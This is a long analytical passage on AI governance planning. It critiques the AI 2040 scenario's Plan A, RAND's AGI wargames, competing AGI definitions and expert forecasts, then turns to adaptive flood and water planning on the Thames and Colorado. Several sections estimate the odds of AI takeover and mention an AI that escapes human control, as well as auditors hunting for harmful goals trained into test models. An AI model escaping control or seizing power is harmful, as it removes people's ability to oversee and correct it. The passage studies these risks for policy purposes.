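China's consent is a different kind of assumption because, for Washington, it is a prediction. The team addresses its recommendation to American policymakers, and a president can propose an agreement but cannot decide that China will sign it. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy cannot just assume the political change it needs. This is a fair criticism of the story, which tests what happens after the agreement much better than it tests how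 to get one. The team does at least show its own doubt by giving low odds of 3 to 15 percent. One critic quoted by Zvi thinks China would accept equality with the US in AI but not a permanent second place, and Plan A gives the US 35 percent of the world's computing power by 2040 and China 20 percent.

Politicians might also prefer a government takeover of the AI companies, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* leaves out. A reader of the scenario's announcement asked why the US government doesn't do this. If voters dislike the companies and candidates compete to sound tough, a takeover is an obvious promise to make. By the team's own test, the scenario should explain why no candidate makes it.

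The 50 percent growth rate drew the most criticism. James Pethokoukis of AEI called such growth close to "science fantasy". The rate is more than three times that in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario for 2030. Sources give different employment figures for the scenario. Hamamoto found 17 percent of people in work in 2038, while the summary of 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives 8 percent by the mid-2030s. The team has revised the scenario several times, so anyone who quotes a number should say which version it comes from.

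Zvi thinks the recommendations would still make sense if growth were much slower. That is true of chip tracking and open research, but less so of the yearly payments to citizens, which reach about a million dollars per American adult by 2035 and give people a reason to support the agreement. With 3 percent growth, the team would need another way to keep voters patient for ten years.

### Who gets to see the research

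Ajeya Cotra works at METR, which recently assessed the risk of AI companies losing control of their systems. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, she uses this experience to explain what open research would change. METR had to tell the companies in advance which facts it wanted and how each related to the risk. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form people can't read, but it couldn't ask for a detailed description of the training process. Company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a tiny group at METR could discuss them. When other researchers finally saw the material, they raised many points the group had missed.

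Under Plan A, outsiders could look at everything from the first day. Regulators could also write simpler rules, because rival companies would see when a company broke the spirit of a rule and would have good reason to complain.

Cotra has doubts about whether this is achievable, because the government would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the US would lose much of its lead over China. She expects a weaker system based on outside auditors, some working inside the companies. She thinks this could help a lot, but would leave people less sure that they can trust the AI.

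The team has also considered weaker versions of openness, but it prefers full openness because it fears bad regulation more than secret AI projects. If it worried more about secret projects, it could recommend keeping researchers and computers inside secure sites and letting American and Chinese auditors release edited reports. Fewer algorithms would leak, but the public would have to rely on a small group of auditors to notice a flawed safety argument.

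### What happens if the agreement collapses

Plan A holds back algorithmic progress while the stock of chips keeps growing. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson warns that this would make a later race far more dangerous. Under the plan, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The team itself estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster.

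2033: 5 × 5 = 25 times faster

2040: 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 times faster

An explosion that would have taken a year without the agreement would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. Companies would also have published algorithms that regulators judged too dangerous to use, and a country that broke the agreement could start using them immediately.

AI 2040 proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". The US builds its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China builds its own in Canada. The chips need regular permission from the other country to keep running. If one country cheats, the other withdraws its permission and destroys the data centres.

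Davidson doubts that this would work. Detecting a violation might take days, by which time the cheat could have copied its new AI elsewhere. The victim might also decide not to strike, because the fear of retaliation that discourages nuclear attacks would also discourage the attack that is supposed to enforce the agreement. If China destroyed American data centres, it would lose its own, and probably the factories and robots that most of its economy had come to depend on. The countries keep some older chips in storage, but the US has ten times as many of these as China. After mutual destruction, China would therefore have a tenth of America's computing power instead of more than half.

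Davidson suggests programming AI to strike without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but it would leave the decision to use force to AI while it is still unclear whether AI can be trusted.

Davidson's main alternative is to freeze chip production and improve AI slowly through better algorithms. A later race would be slower, and governments could still add chips if they changed their minds, which is easier than dismantling data centres that people have come to rely on. But better algorithms can leak to secret projects and may produce AI whose reasoning people cannot read. With more computing power, developers can use larger models that reason in plain language. He isn't sure which approach is safer but would start with algorithms.

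One advantage of letting the stock of chips grow under Plan A is that chips hidden earlier become less important. The scenario equates 0.001 percent of the world's computing power in 2029 with about 2,800 H100s, a common type of Nvidia AI chip, so a cheat who hid 1 percent would have the equivalent of 2.8 million. By 2034 the world has the equivalent of 60 billion, and the same hidden chips are only 0.005 percent of the total. If governments froze chip production instead, the cheat's share would stay at 1 percent.

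The disagreement is easier to see in the team's own numbers. Friedman reports its estimate that the agreement has a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Lifland gives Plan A a 72 percent chance of avoiding a takeover. Even if every lasting agreement succeeded, that would account for only 52 of the 72 points. The other 20 would have to come from agreements that failed:

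20 / 48 = 42 percent

So the world would have to avoid a takeover in at least 42 percent of the cases where the agreement fails, compared with 25 percent in a race from the start. The two estimates come from separate analyses, and an impaired agreement may still do some good. But together they imply that a failed Plan A is better than Plan D, which Davidson's argument gives a reason to doubt. He still thinks Plan A's basic logic is sound. If the race is almost certain to end in disaster, a failed agreement that speeds it up adds little risk, but if the risk is only 10 percent, a failed agreement could add a great deal.

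### Ten steps at 80 percent

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, first thought that too many unlikely things had to go right in Plan A. Suppose the plan needs ten steps, such as China's consent, reliable inspections and a solution to alignment, and each has an 80 percent chance. If they are independent and all necessary, the chance of success is:

0.8¹⁰ = 0.107, or about 11 percent

This is a useful warning against accepting a story because each step sounds reasonable. But the result depends on how many steps the critic divides the story into. Someone who splits the same plan into twenty steps and still gives each an 80 percent chance gets about 1 percent overall.

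The steps are also unlikely to be independent. In an invented example, governments cooperate in half of all worlds, and each step there has a 98 percent chance of success. In the other half, each step has a 62 percent chance. The average for each step is still 80 percent. All ten steps succeed in 82 percent of the cooperative worlds and in less than 1 percent of the others, so the overall chance is about 41 percent. Dependence can also lower the chance of success, for example if growth in chips helps alignment research but makes the agreement harder to maintain.

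Some steps may not be necessary. Greenblatt argues that Plan A is fairly robust to partial or poor implementation. If the plan could survive the failure of any one of the ten independent steps, its chance of success would rise from 11 to 38 percent.

Hobbhahn himself came to think that his reaction mostly showed how hard the problem is, and he calls Plan A the best plan available. That defence needs a comparison, because even the best plan might be worse than not having one. Take the pessimistic 11 percent, and suppose the race would avoid a takeover 25 percent of the time, as Lifland estimates. If a failed Plan A simply returns the world to that race, the total is:

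0.11 + 0.89 × 0.25 = 0.33

Trying Plan A then gives a 33 percent chance of avoiding a takeover, compared with 25 percent for racing, even though the plan will probably fail. If Davidson is right that the later race would be more dangerous, and the chance of avoiding a takeover after a failure is only 10 percent, the total falls to 20 percent and trying is worse than racing. The two options are equal when the chance after a failure is about 16 percent. A critic of Plan A should therefore focus on the consequences of its failure, because a long list of unlikely steps cannot show that trying it is a bad idea.

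### A halt instead of a slowdown

Some people who accept most of the team's assumptions want to stop AI development altogether. One is Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international agreement similar to Plan S. The version of Plan S in *AI 2040* covers 99 percent of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2030. Governments ban large training runs and research into better algorithms, which makes progress at least ten times slower, while companies continue to run existing models.

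Both sides believe that superintelligence could come soon, that companies will not stop by themselves and that governments can track chips. The team writes that Plan S might even be better than Plan A, and concedes that well-meaning regulators without much expertise are less likely to get a ban wrong because it is simpler. The recommendations differ because of two other assumptions.

The team doubts that a halt would last. It expects even a well-run halt to collapse into another race within about a decade. During the halt, safety researchers would learn less because they would have no better models to study. Plan A offers people visible benefits while they wait. The history of arms control gives some reason for pessimism about both plans. The START treaties between the US and Russia held for decades before the last one expired in 2026, but the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two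 years.

Soares doubts that people and AI working together would solve alignment during Plan A, and expects them to converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer would probably be that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, and that people would be unlikely to listen. If he is right, the extra safety research that makes Plan A attractive to the team could produce false confidence.

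He still sees some hope in trying Plan A, because it might produce evidence that persuades governments to switch to Plan S. They would be more likely to switch if they agreed in advance on what evidence would be enough. For example, they could ask independent teams to find harmful goals that others had deliberately trained into test models, and halt all further scaling if the teams missed more than a set share. By 2035, however, Plan A would have filled the world with data centres, and most adults in the US would depend on the income from them. Switching then would mean asking people to give up a million dollars a year, whereas a government that began with a halt could relax it later without asking for that sacrifice.

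## RAND's exercises and the meaning of AGI

*AI 2040* has an American president offer China a deal. In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, officials and analysts have rehearsed the kind of meeting at which a president's advisers would decide what to recommend. The players face an AI crisis, and they disagree about how to respond partly because they disagree about what AGI is.

### A crisis in two turns

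Each exercise lasts two hours and needs no preparation. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual format. Ten to 16 people play members of the Principals Committee, the top officials who advise the president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. An expert briefs the players, who discuss the options their fictional staffs have prepared and recommend a course to the president. Then the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and the players repeat the process.

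RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* mentions that RAND had used the method before, for instance to study nuclear proliferation. Girven, a member of the team, counted 52 runs of nine AGI scenarios in about a year, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders among the players. The runs took more than 1,400 player hours, which works out at 13 or 14 people per run. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

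*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one scenario. In the first turn, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks the government for direct support because it has passed a performance threshold that it says represents AGI.

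The players had to judge whether either claim was believable and decide whether the US should speed up its own AI, obstruct China's or seek an understanding with Beijing. Many wanted more capital investment and looser energy rules, and some looked for ways to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American AI or countering China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding.

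Sarma and colleagues cite these exercises as evidence that recommendations "varied dramatically" with the players' definition of AGI and the time they thought they had. According to Predd and colleagues, a player's definition of AGI shaped how long the government seemed to have, which in turn shaped the recommendation. For example, someone who thinks of AGI as software that can do most office work may think there are years to negotiate, while someone who thinks of it as AI that rapidly improves itself may think there are weeks. Players who believed that the first country with AGI would gain an advantage over all others wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

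### What six runs can show

The exercises are a good way to find out what officials would want to know. In Two Moonshots, officials wanted the government to be able to check a company's or a rival's claims about AI, and to assess quickly whether being first brings a lasting advantage. A government can start building these abilities before a crisis.

Other scenarios in the series produced a similar pattern. In Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack of unknown origin kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Players wanted to deter China from moving against Taiwan if China was responsible, but to work with China to lock down networks if the culprit was an AI system that had escaped human control. They thought the US could hardly do both, though they found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*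 (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in ten runs about an AI-designed virus, with 119 participants, responses depended partly on whether players saw AI as a "force multiplier or a game changer" for biological threats.

The repetition is less impressive than it looks, because RAND's notetakers were looking for issues that decisions depended on and so were likely to find some.

An exercise of this kind can't show which recommendation would work. RAND writes both turns in advance, so the American company makes its request whatever the players have just recommended about China, and nobody calculates what would have happened under their policy. The exercise links a claimed capability to a policy choice, but doesn't follow the chain through to an outcome. Smith and colleagues say that RAND will try to judge which policies are best only after many more runs.

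It is also hard to tell how much the definition mattered. The players brought their own, and someone who already feared China may have been drawn to a definition under which AGI decides the contest. RAND could separate the definition's effect from that of players' prior views by assigning definitions to groups at random, though six runs would barely be enough. There are 20 ways to give three groups a dramatic definition and three a modest one. Even if every group with the dramatic definition took a harder line than every group with the modest one, that result would occur by chance one time in 20.

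The choice of players matters too. In the four runs of Robot Insurgency, 33 of the 50 players were analysts from RAND and other organisations, and 17 were current or former government officials. Eleven of the officials played in the same run. Another run had only one official among its 12 players, so it is better evidence of how analysts argue than of what a cabinet would do.

### One system, eight definitions

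As an invented example, suppose the company in Two Moonshots has built a system that can do 60 percent of all paid work, measured by wages, at least as well as a typical worker. It can do nearly everything in AI research, but in most other professions there is at least one essential task it cannot do. It keeps no memory of a project once the project is over, acts only on instructions and cannot run a physical laboratory. Few firms use it yet.

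Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI or closely related ideas. The right-hand column applies them to the invented system.

| Definition | What the AI must do | Invented system |
|---|---|---|
| Economic task completion, as in OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work, at or above human level | Passes if "most" means more than half |
| High-level machine intelligence | Most professions, at least as well as a typical person | Fails, because it can do few professions completely |
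| Top-expert-dominating AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks, at least as well as the best professionals | Fails |
| Cognitive equivalence | Match a well-educated adult in ten areas, such as reasoning and memory | Fails on memory |
| Autonomous goal-pursuit | Form and pursue complex goals by itself | Fails |
| Recursive self-improvement | All or nearly all of AI research and development | Passes |
| Automated science | New research at expert level, from hypothesis to experiment | Fails outside AI research |
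| Transformative AI | Change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did | Not yet |

The company could tell the president that it had AGI while a sceptical adviser said that nobody did, and both could be telling the truth. The adviser might then recommend waiting, even though a system that can do nearly all AI research may be about to speed up AI progress. The row on AI research matters more for this decision than whether the system is called AGI.

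A numerical definition of AGI doesn't solve the problem, because systems with the same score can have different abilities. On the test of cognitive equivalence, GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. If the test's ten areas count equally, a system that is perfect in nine but has no long-term memory scores 90 percent. A system that is slightly weak in all ten could also score 90 percent. The two would be useful for different jobs and dangerous in different ways.

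Some researchers conclude that AGI cannot be coherently forecast, because AI may remain far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. A system that beats people in 80 percent of areas could be close to AGI or far from it, depending on how hard the other 20 percent are. Sarma and colleagues reply that a definition covering every task is still coherent, even if progress towards it is hard to interpret. Forecasts can use that definition, but it doesn't help a government much, since dangerous systems could arrive long before one that can do every task.

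The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on a workshop where participants from Congress, research institutes and industry broadly agreed that the concept of AGI was contested, that the risks were serious, and that they would grow with AI's abilities rather than begin at a single milestone. A government that accepts this can stop using the term AGI and name the ability it cares about, such as automating AI research. It then needs a separate test for each danger, which is more work than arguing over one definition but gives the testers something to measure.

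### When a government should act

The invented system could become transformative AI without any technical change if enough firms started using it. Sarma and colleagues avoid this confusion by distinguishing three stages: a capability exists, firms deploy it, and society changes. Security policy depends on the first stage and labour policy on the last.

For security, acting at the first stage means that someone outside the company must be able to test a model before its release. The government therefore needs access to unreleased systems and must have staff who can assess them. The testers also have to consider whether people could carry out a model's instructions for a weapon, since instructions that hardly anyone can follow are less dangerous. Sarma and colleagues advise security planners to assume that AI will progress at the faster end of the plausible range, because an unexpected weapon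 would do much more harm than setting up a testing team that proves unnecessary.

They acknowledge that this argument can go too far, because it could justify almost any precaution. Early regulation may favour large companies that can afford lawyers, hold back open-source developers and discourage research. Officials may underestimate this harm because nobody can count the projects that people never started. These risks make a licensing law harder to defend than a testing team. Research funding and training should continue whatever the forecasts are, because stopping and restarting them is expensive.

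The stages also help with the question that divided the players of Two Moonshots. The American company's claim concerns the first stage, but much of the advantage that players expected from AGI would come only after deployment. Sarma and colleagues cite Jeffrey Ding, who argues that past technological revolutions favoured the countries that spread a technology through their economies, not necessarily those that invented it. If AGI follows this pattern, being first by six months brings little advantage, and risking a conflict with China for it would be foolish. The main reason to doubt the comparison is that AI, unlike electricity, might automate research into its own improvement, which could turn a six-month lead into a much larger one before any factory has adopted it.

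Labour policy can usually wait for measurable job losses, but Sarma and colleagues raise the serious objection that unemployment insurance, retraining programmes and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs take years to legislate and set up. A government that starts only when it can see the losses will leave people unprotected in the meantime.

An invented calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose 50,000 people have lost their jobs to AI when the statistics first show it, and the total doubles every six months. If the government then needs three years to set up a support scheme, the total on opening day is:

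50,000 × 2⁶ = 3.2 million people

If it has already passed the law and trained the staff, and needs only three months to begin payments, the total is:

50,000 × 2^0.5 = about 71,000 people

Both governments acted on observed job losses. The second had prepared, but it could still let officials decide when to start paying, which is consistent with Sarma and colleagues' doubts about automatic triggers. If losses rose by only 5 percent every six months, the slower government would have about 67,000 people to help, and preparation would matter much less. The case for preparing therefore depends on the possibility of a sudden change. Sarma and colleagues add that after such a change new jobs might not appear in time, in which case retraining would fail even if the courses were ready.

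### 2047 or 2116

People who forecast AGI have the same trouble with its meaning as people who respond to it. A 2023 survey asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be better than people at every task. The median estimate of the year by which this had a 50 percent chance of happening was 2047. For the full automation of labour, it was 2116. A pension planner could not use these answers, because someone who starts work in 2027 at the age of 20 would be 40 on the first date and 109 on the second.

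Sarma and colleagues explain part of the gap by saying that full automation also requires firms to deploy the technology. But the researchers who ran the survey told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption in both questions. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. The researchers assigned the two versions at random, so differences between the groups of respondents cannot easily explain a gap of 69 years. Perhaps "every task" made people think of computer work, and "every occupation" made them think of surgeons and plumbers.

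The gap is much larger than the effect of actual news about AI. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for AI being able to do every task moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047. Even with the same definition, changing how the question is asked can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. A journalist who compared two surveys with slightly different questions could easily report a change of mind that had not happened. The direction of the change is more reliable than either date, because the median for full automation also moved closer, from 2164 to 2116.

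Even Sarma and colleagues, who document the problem, describe high-level machine intelligence in one place as outperforming people at every task and in another as carrying out most professions as well as a typical person. An AI that matched the average accountant, lawyer and nurse might meet the second description but fall far short of the first.

Experts would still disagree if the questions were better worded. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Clear questions would at least show which disagreements are about more than wording.

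### The experts and the Riemann hypothesis

In the 2025 panel mentioned at the beginning, a quarter of the experts put AI's chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 30 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 81 percent or more. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, 14 years before that date.

Whether that settles the question depends on how much help from a mathematician it allows. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster discusses a question with the same 2040 date that also counts AI "substantially assisting" with a solution, a phrase he calls highly subjective. The institute addresses this with a panel of five mathematicians who specialise in the relevant field.

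Other forecasters answered questions that sound almost the same. Metaculus, a website where people make and score forecasts, set a stricter condition in *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024). *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) asked about whichever problem is solved next.

| Question | Forecast | Does the proof count? |
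|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute: AI solves a problem or substantially assists | Quarter of experts at 30% or less, quarter at 81% or more, by 2040 | Very probably, as Claude made a crucial suggestion |
| Metaculus: AI operates independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Median of December 2035, from 17 people | No, because Alpöge guided the search |
| isinlor: AI solves the next problem | 38%, from 230 people, in late 2025 | Depends on whether joint work counts |

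A forecaster could therefore have been badly wrong on the first question and still be right on the second with the same beliefs about AI.

On the first question, the proof counts against the pessimists, though one event cannot refute a forecast of 30 percent. The early date is more informative. Spread evenly over 15 years, a 30 percent chance is about 2 percent a year, and an 81 percent chance is about 5 percent. Most experts probably thought the early years less likely than the later ones, so the result came sooner than even many optimists would have predicted.

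The question concerned a capability, in a field where computers can check the answer, so the proof is weak evidence of when firms will replace accountants or of how well experts predict other developments. But it does weaken the case for planning around the median expert, as does an older analysis cited by Sarma and colleagues, which found that experts' predictions about when AI would arrive looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed. A security planner who had relied on the pessimistic quarter would have been unprepared for this result, and could now reasonably give more weight to fast progress in similar fields, such as cryptography.

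### An official new name for AI

On 29 September 2026, an executive order told US federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order did not change the legal definition. Laws that applied to artificial intelligence before the order still cover the same systems, and an agency's use of the new term does not change a company's duties.

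The order does make documents harder to compare. *AI 2040* uses "superintelligence" in its usual sense, but in the new federal vocabulary the term covers all AI. An official who read that the AI Futures Project wanted to postpone superintelligence could mistake this for a proposal to ban even a program that sorts a tax office's mail.

Forecasters also have to be careful about how they word questions. In August 2026, the question "Will a US agency report using superintelligence by 2027?" would have been about a huge technical advance. By October, an agency could have made the answer yes just by updating its website.

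## How flood and water planners decide when to change course

Sea level is easier to define than AGI, but the people who plan London's flood defences still disagree about how much it will rise this century. The Environment Agency's *TE2100 Plan* (2012), which covers the tidal Thames from west London to the sea until 2100, does not require them to agree. The agency, which manages flood risk in England, identified which measures become necessary as the water rises and left the dates open to revision.

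The main danger is a storm in the North Sea that pushes extra water up the estuary at high tide. In 2012 about 1.25 million people lived or worked on the floodplain, behind 330 kilometres of walls and embankments. The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river in east London, closes when the agency expects very high water. It protects central London against a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year.

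### How much water to plan for

The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) is based on a sea level rise of 90 centimetres over the century. The agency thought the sea would probably rise by 20 to 90 centimetres. Melting polar ice could bring the total to 2 metres, but the agency considered this highly unlikely.

For stress tests, the agency used a more extreme number, the possible increase in the highest water level during a storm surge. It started with 4.2 metres and lowered this to 2.7 metres after research with the Met Office, the national weather service. Because the worst case was now milder, the agency dropped its most drastic option, a barrage that would shut out the tide permanently. Reeder and Ranger report in *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?* that the correction did not change the recommendations for the near future. This is a good sign for the method, although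 Reeder worked for the agency and an upward correction would have been a harder test.

The planners began with the defences and turned to detailed climate projections later. They asked how much extra water the walls could hold back, when the Barrier would no longer meet the 1 in 1,000 standard, and how far engineers could improve it. They also looked for a point beyond which defences would not be enough. At 5 metres of sea-level rise, London would be difficult to protect in its current form, and people might have to leave some areas.

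In the chain from driver to outcome, warming is the driver and the water level takes the place of AI capability. Flood risk is the effect on society, walls and barriers are the policy choice, and the remaining risk is the outcome. Engineers can calculate fairly well whether a given water level will overtop a given wall. The worst uncertainty comes earlier in the chain, in how quickly ice sheets melt, whereas AI scenarios are weakest in the middle.

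### A map of the next measures

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) turned this kind of planning into a general method, dynamic adaptive policy pathways, and illustrated it with the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. Planners work out the conditions under which each measure would no longer meet its objective, known as its adaptation tipping point. They then draw a map, similar to a metro map, of the measures that could replace it at that point. Each route through the map is a policy pathway. Planners also choose what to monitor and the value at which they must start preparing to switch.

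The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* contains the information for such a map.

| In place | Why it stops being enough | Expected date | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walls downstream of the Barrier | They are too low for storm tides. | 2040 | Raise some by 30 to 60 cm, then by another 100 to 150 cm by 2070. |
| Walls upstream of the Barrier | Regular high tides would overtop them unless the Barrier closed very often. | 2050 | Raise some by 50 cm, and again by 2090. |
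| The Thames Barrier | It no longer gives the required protection against storm tides. | 2070 | Upgrade it, with or without areas to store flood water, or build a new barrier at one of two sites downstream. |
| Any barrier with one set of gates | It would have to close for many ordinary high tides. | 2120 | Add a second set of gates, and locks for ships. |

The agency also lists three ways to build the second gates and locks by 2070, but it cannot justify their cost under current projections. It expects to need them by 2120 whatever it builds first, so the routes diverge in 2070 but lead to similar barriers fifty years later. Much later, the barrage might become an option again as the final step.

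If the projections change, the agency moves the dates but keeps the heights. Scientists who expect very different rates of sea-level rise can therefore agree on the whole map. The London Climate Change Partnership's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives an exact threshold for the first raising of the downstream walls, which is when the 1 in 1,000 water level at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, exceeds 5.24 metres above the national reference height.

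### The best average and the smallest regret

The agency rejected building one enormous set of defences at the start because it judged this expensive and damaging to the environment, and feared the defences would be a "white elephant" if the water rose slowly. An invented example shows how planners can compare such choices without knowing the probabilities. A coastal town can build a low wall, a high wall, or a wall with foundations strong enough for engineers to raise it later. The table gives each option's total cost over the century, including flood damage, in billions of pounds.

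| Policy | Slow rise | Medium rise | Fast rise | Average | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 2 | 4 | 15 | 7.0 | 6 |
| Wall that can be raised | 4 | 7 | 11 | 7.3 | 3 |
| High wall | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9.0 | 7 |

A policy's regret is how much more it costs than the cheapest policy for the same future. If the sea rises fast, the high wall is cheapest at 9 billion, so the low wall's regret is 15 − 9 = 6 billion. If the sea rises slowly, the low wall is cheapest at 2 billion, and the high wall's regret is 7 billion. The wall that can be raised is never the cheapest, but its regret is at most 3 billion in either future.

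The low wall has the best average only because the calculation treats the three futures as equally likely. If the chance of a fast rise is 39 percent instead of 33, and the other two futures share the rest equally, the wall that can be raised has the better average. A town council that cannot tell whether the chance is 33 or 39 percent has little reason to rely on the average.

Regret also has a weakness, because it depends on which futures the analyst includes. If the table leaves out the fast rise, the low wall has no regret. Someone can therefore favor an expensive wall by adding an extreme future, or a cheap one by leaving it out. An analyst who uses regret still has to justify the range of futures, as the Environment Agency did when it commissioned research on its worst case.

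### Thousands of futures on the Colorado

The planners of the Colorado River Basin Study had more than 20,000 futures to consider, too many to fit in a table. The river supplies cities and farms in seven American states and Mexico. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the river's largest dams, published the study in 2012. RAND researchers helped with the analysis, using robust decision making, the approach Lempert and colleagues had proposed.

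The analysts took possible river flows from measurements, tree rings that record older droughts, and climate models. They combined these with different assumptions about water demand and how the dams would operate. A computer model then calculated reservoir levels and water deliveries for each combination.

The analysts next used a computer to search the results for conditions that the failures had in common. In an invented example, a plan fails in 200 of 1,000 futures, and 150 of those failures occur among the 180 futures with both low average flow and a severe drought. These two conditions cover 75 percent of the failures, and the plan fails in 83 percent of the futures that meet them. Broader conditions would cover more failures but also include more futures in which the plan works, so the analyst has to balance the two.

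Lake Mead, the largest reservoir on the Colorado, was in danger of falling below a critical level when the river's long-term average flow was below 15 million acre-feet a year (about 18.5 cubic kilometres) and an eight-year drought brought the average for those years below 13 million. The upper part of the basin was in danger of failing to pass on enough water to the states downstream, mainly when the long-term average fell below 13.8 million acre-feet and the flow during an eight-year drought fell below 11.2 million.

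The first pair of numbers was more worrying because 15 million acre-feet was roughly the historical average, so Lake Mead could have problems even without a dramatic change in the climate. Water managers can also monitor both numbers, which is much easier than deciding which of 20,000 futures is coming true. In the analysts' tests, groups of measures such as saving and reusing water made failures rarer but did not eliminate them.

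The thresholds are only as reliable as the model that produced them. A reservoir model mostly tracks water flowing in and out, so people have good reason to trust it. An economist could search the Anthropic Institute's model in the same way for the conditions under which unemployment passes 10 percent, but would first have to add a policy that could fail. The result might be a pair of thresholds, one for the share of automated work and one for the difficulty of changing occupation. Those thresholds would still depend on the guesses about capital and wages built into the model.

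### Choosing what to watch

The Colorado analysts let a computer find the conditions for failure. An older RAND method, assumption-based planning, needs only a written plan and people willing to criticise it. James Dewar and colleagues developed it for the US Army. Planners ask which assumptions the plan would fail without, and which of those might turn out to be wrong. For each one, they look for a signpost that would warn them if the assumption is failing, an action that makes it more likely to hold, and a hedge in case it does not.

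The Thames plan depends on such an assumption. Closing the Barrier too often leaves too little time for maintenance, so the agency has set a limit of 50 closures a year on average. To stay below this limit as the sea rises, it needs forecasts of every high tide to be accurate to within 20 centimetres by 2040. Otherwise it will close the gates on many days when it doesn't need to. The agency checks the accuracy of the forecasts as its signpost. It can invest in better forecasting, and it can hedge by raising the upstream walls earlier.

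The same questions apply to *AI 2040*. Its slowdown would fail if people learned to train dangerous AI on a few ordinary computers. A signpost would be the smallest amount of hardware needed to reproduce last year's best model.

The Environment Agency watches ten indicators, including sea level, storm tides, river flow, the condition of the walls, Barrier closures, wildlife habitat, building on the floodplain and public attitudes to flooding. The plan calls them "triggers for change", but the list gives no threshold for public attitudes that would require action. Most of the indicators prompt a review, in which people decide what to do. The agency checks the indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*.

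### What the review changed

The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) reports on the indicators after the first decade. Sea level at Southend rose by about 15 centimetres between 1911 and 2018, an average of 1.4 millimetres a year, but the rate since 1990 was 3.6 millimetres a year. The agency also adopted the highest of the new national projections, a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100.

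Other indicators were harder to interpret. The agency found that 93 percent of the river flows it analysed had increased over 30 years, but it could not tell whether this was a lasting trend or natural variation. It closed the Barrier 50 times in the stormy year from mid-2013 to mid-2014, but found no statistically significant increase in closures over the decades. A trigger based on a single year would have started an expensive building programme in 2014. The agency's limit applies to the average, which avoids this false alarm but takes longer to detect a real change.

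The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the resulting changes.

| Part of the plan | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the upstream walls by | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide what to do about the Barrier by | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working by | 2070 | 2070 |
| Time for planning the downstream walls | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |

Water levels only partly explain these changes. The upstream deadline moved partly because of the higher projection and a higher estimate of today's high tides. The agency moved the decision on the Barrier because planning and approval take longer than it had allowed, although the Barrier's own deadline stayed the same. The review also reopened the choice between options. Two were the favourites in 2012, but their costs and benefits had since become so similar to those of the others that the agency kept all of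 them open.

### The lead-time rule

A trigger must come early enough to leave time to decide and build before the point of failure. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (2008) reports that planning and building the Thames Barrier and related defences took 30 years after the 1953 flood. The current plan also allows 30 years, from a decision in 2040 to a working system in 2070.

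In August 2026 this schedule came into question. IET's *Thames Barrier may need £20bn replacement decades earlier than predicted* summarises a *Financial Times* report in which officials said that the Barrier would need replacing between 2050 and 2060, at a cost of at least 20 billion pounds. According to Greenwich Wire (2026), this is because the agency has to use the gates more often than it expected. If the officials are right and the work still takes 30 years, the government's decision is due between 2020 and 2030, and a decision in 2040 would come 10 to 20 years too late.

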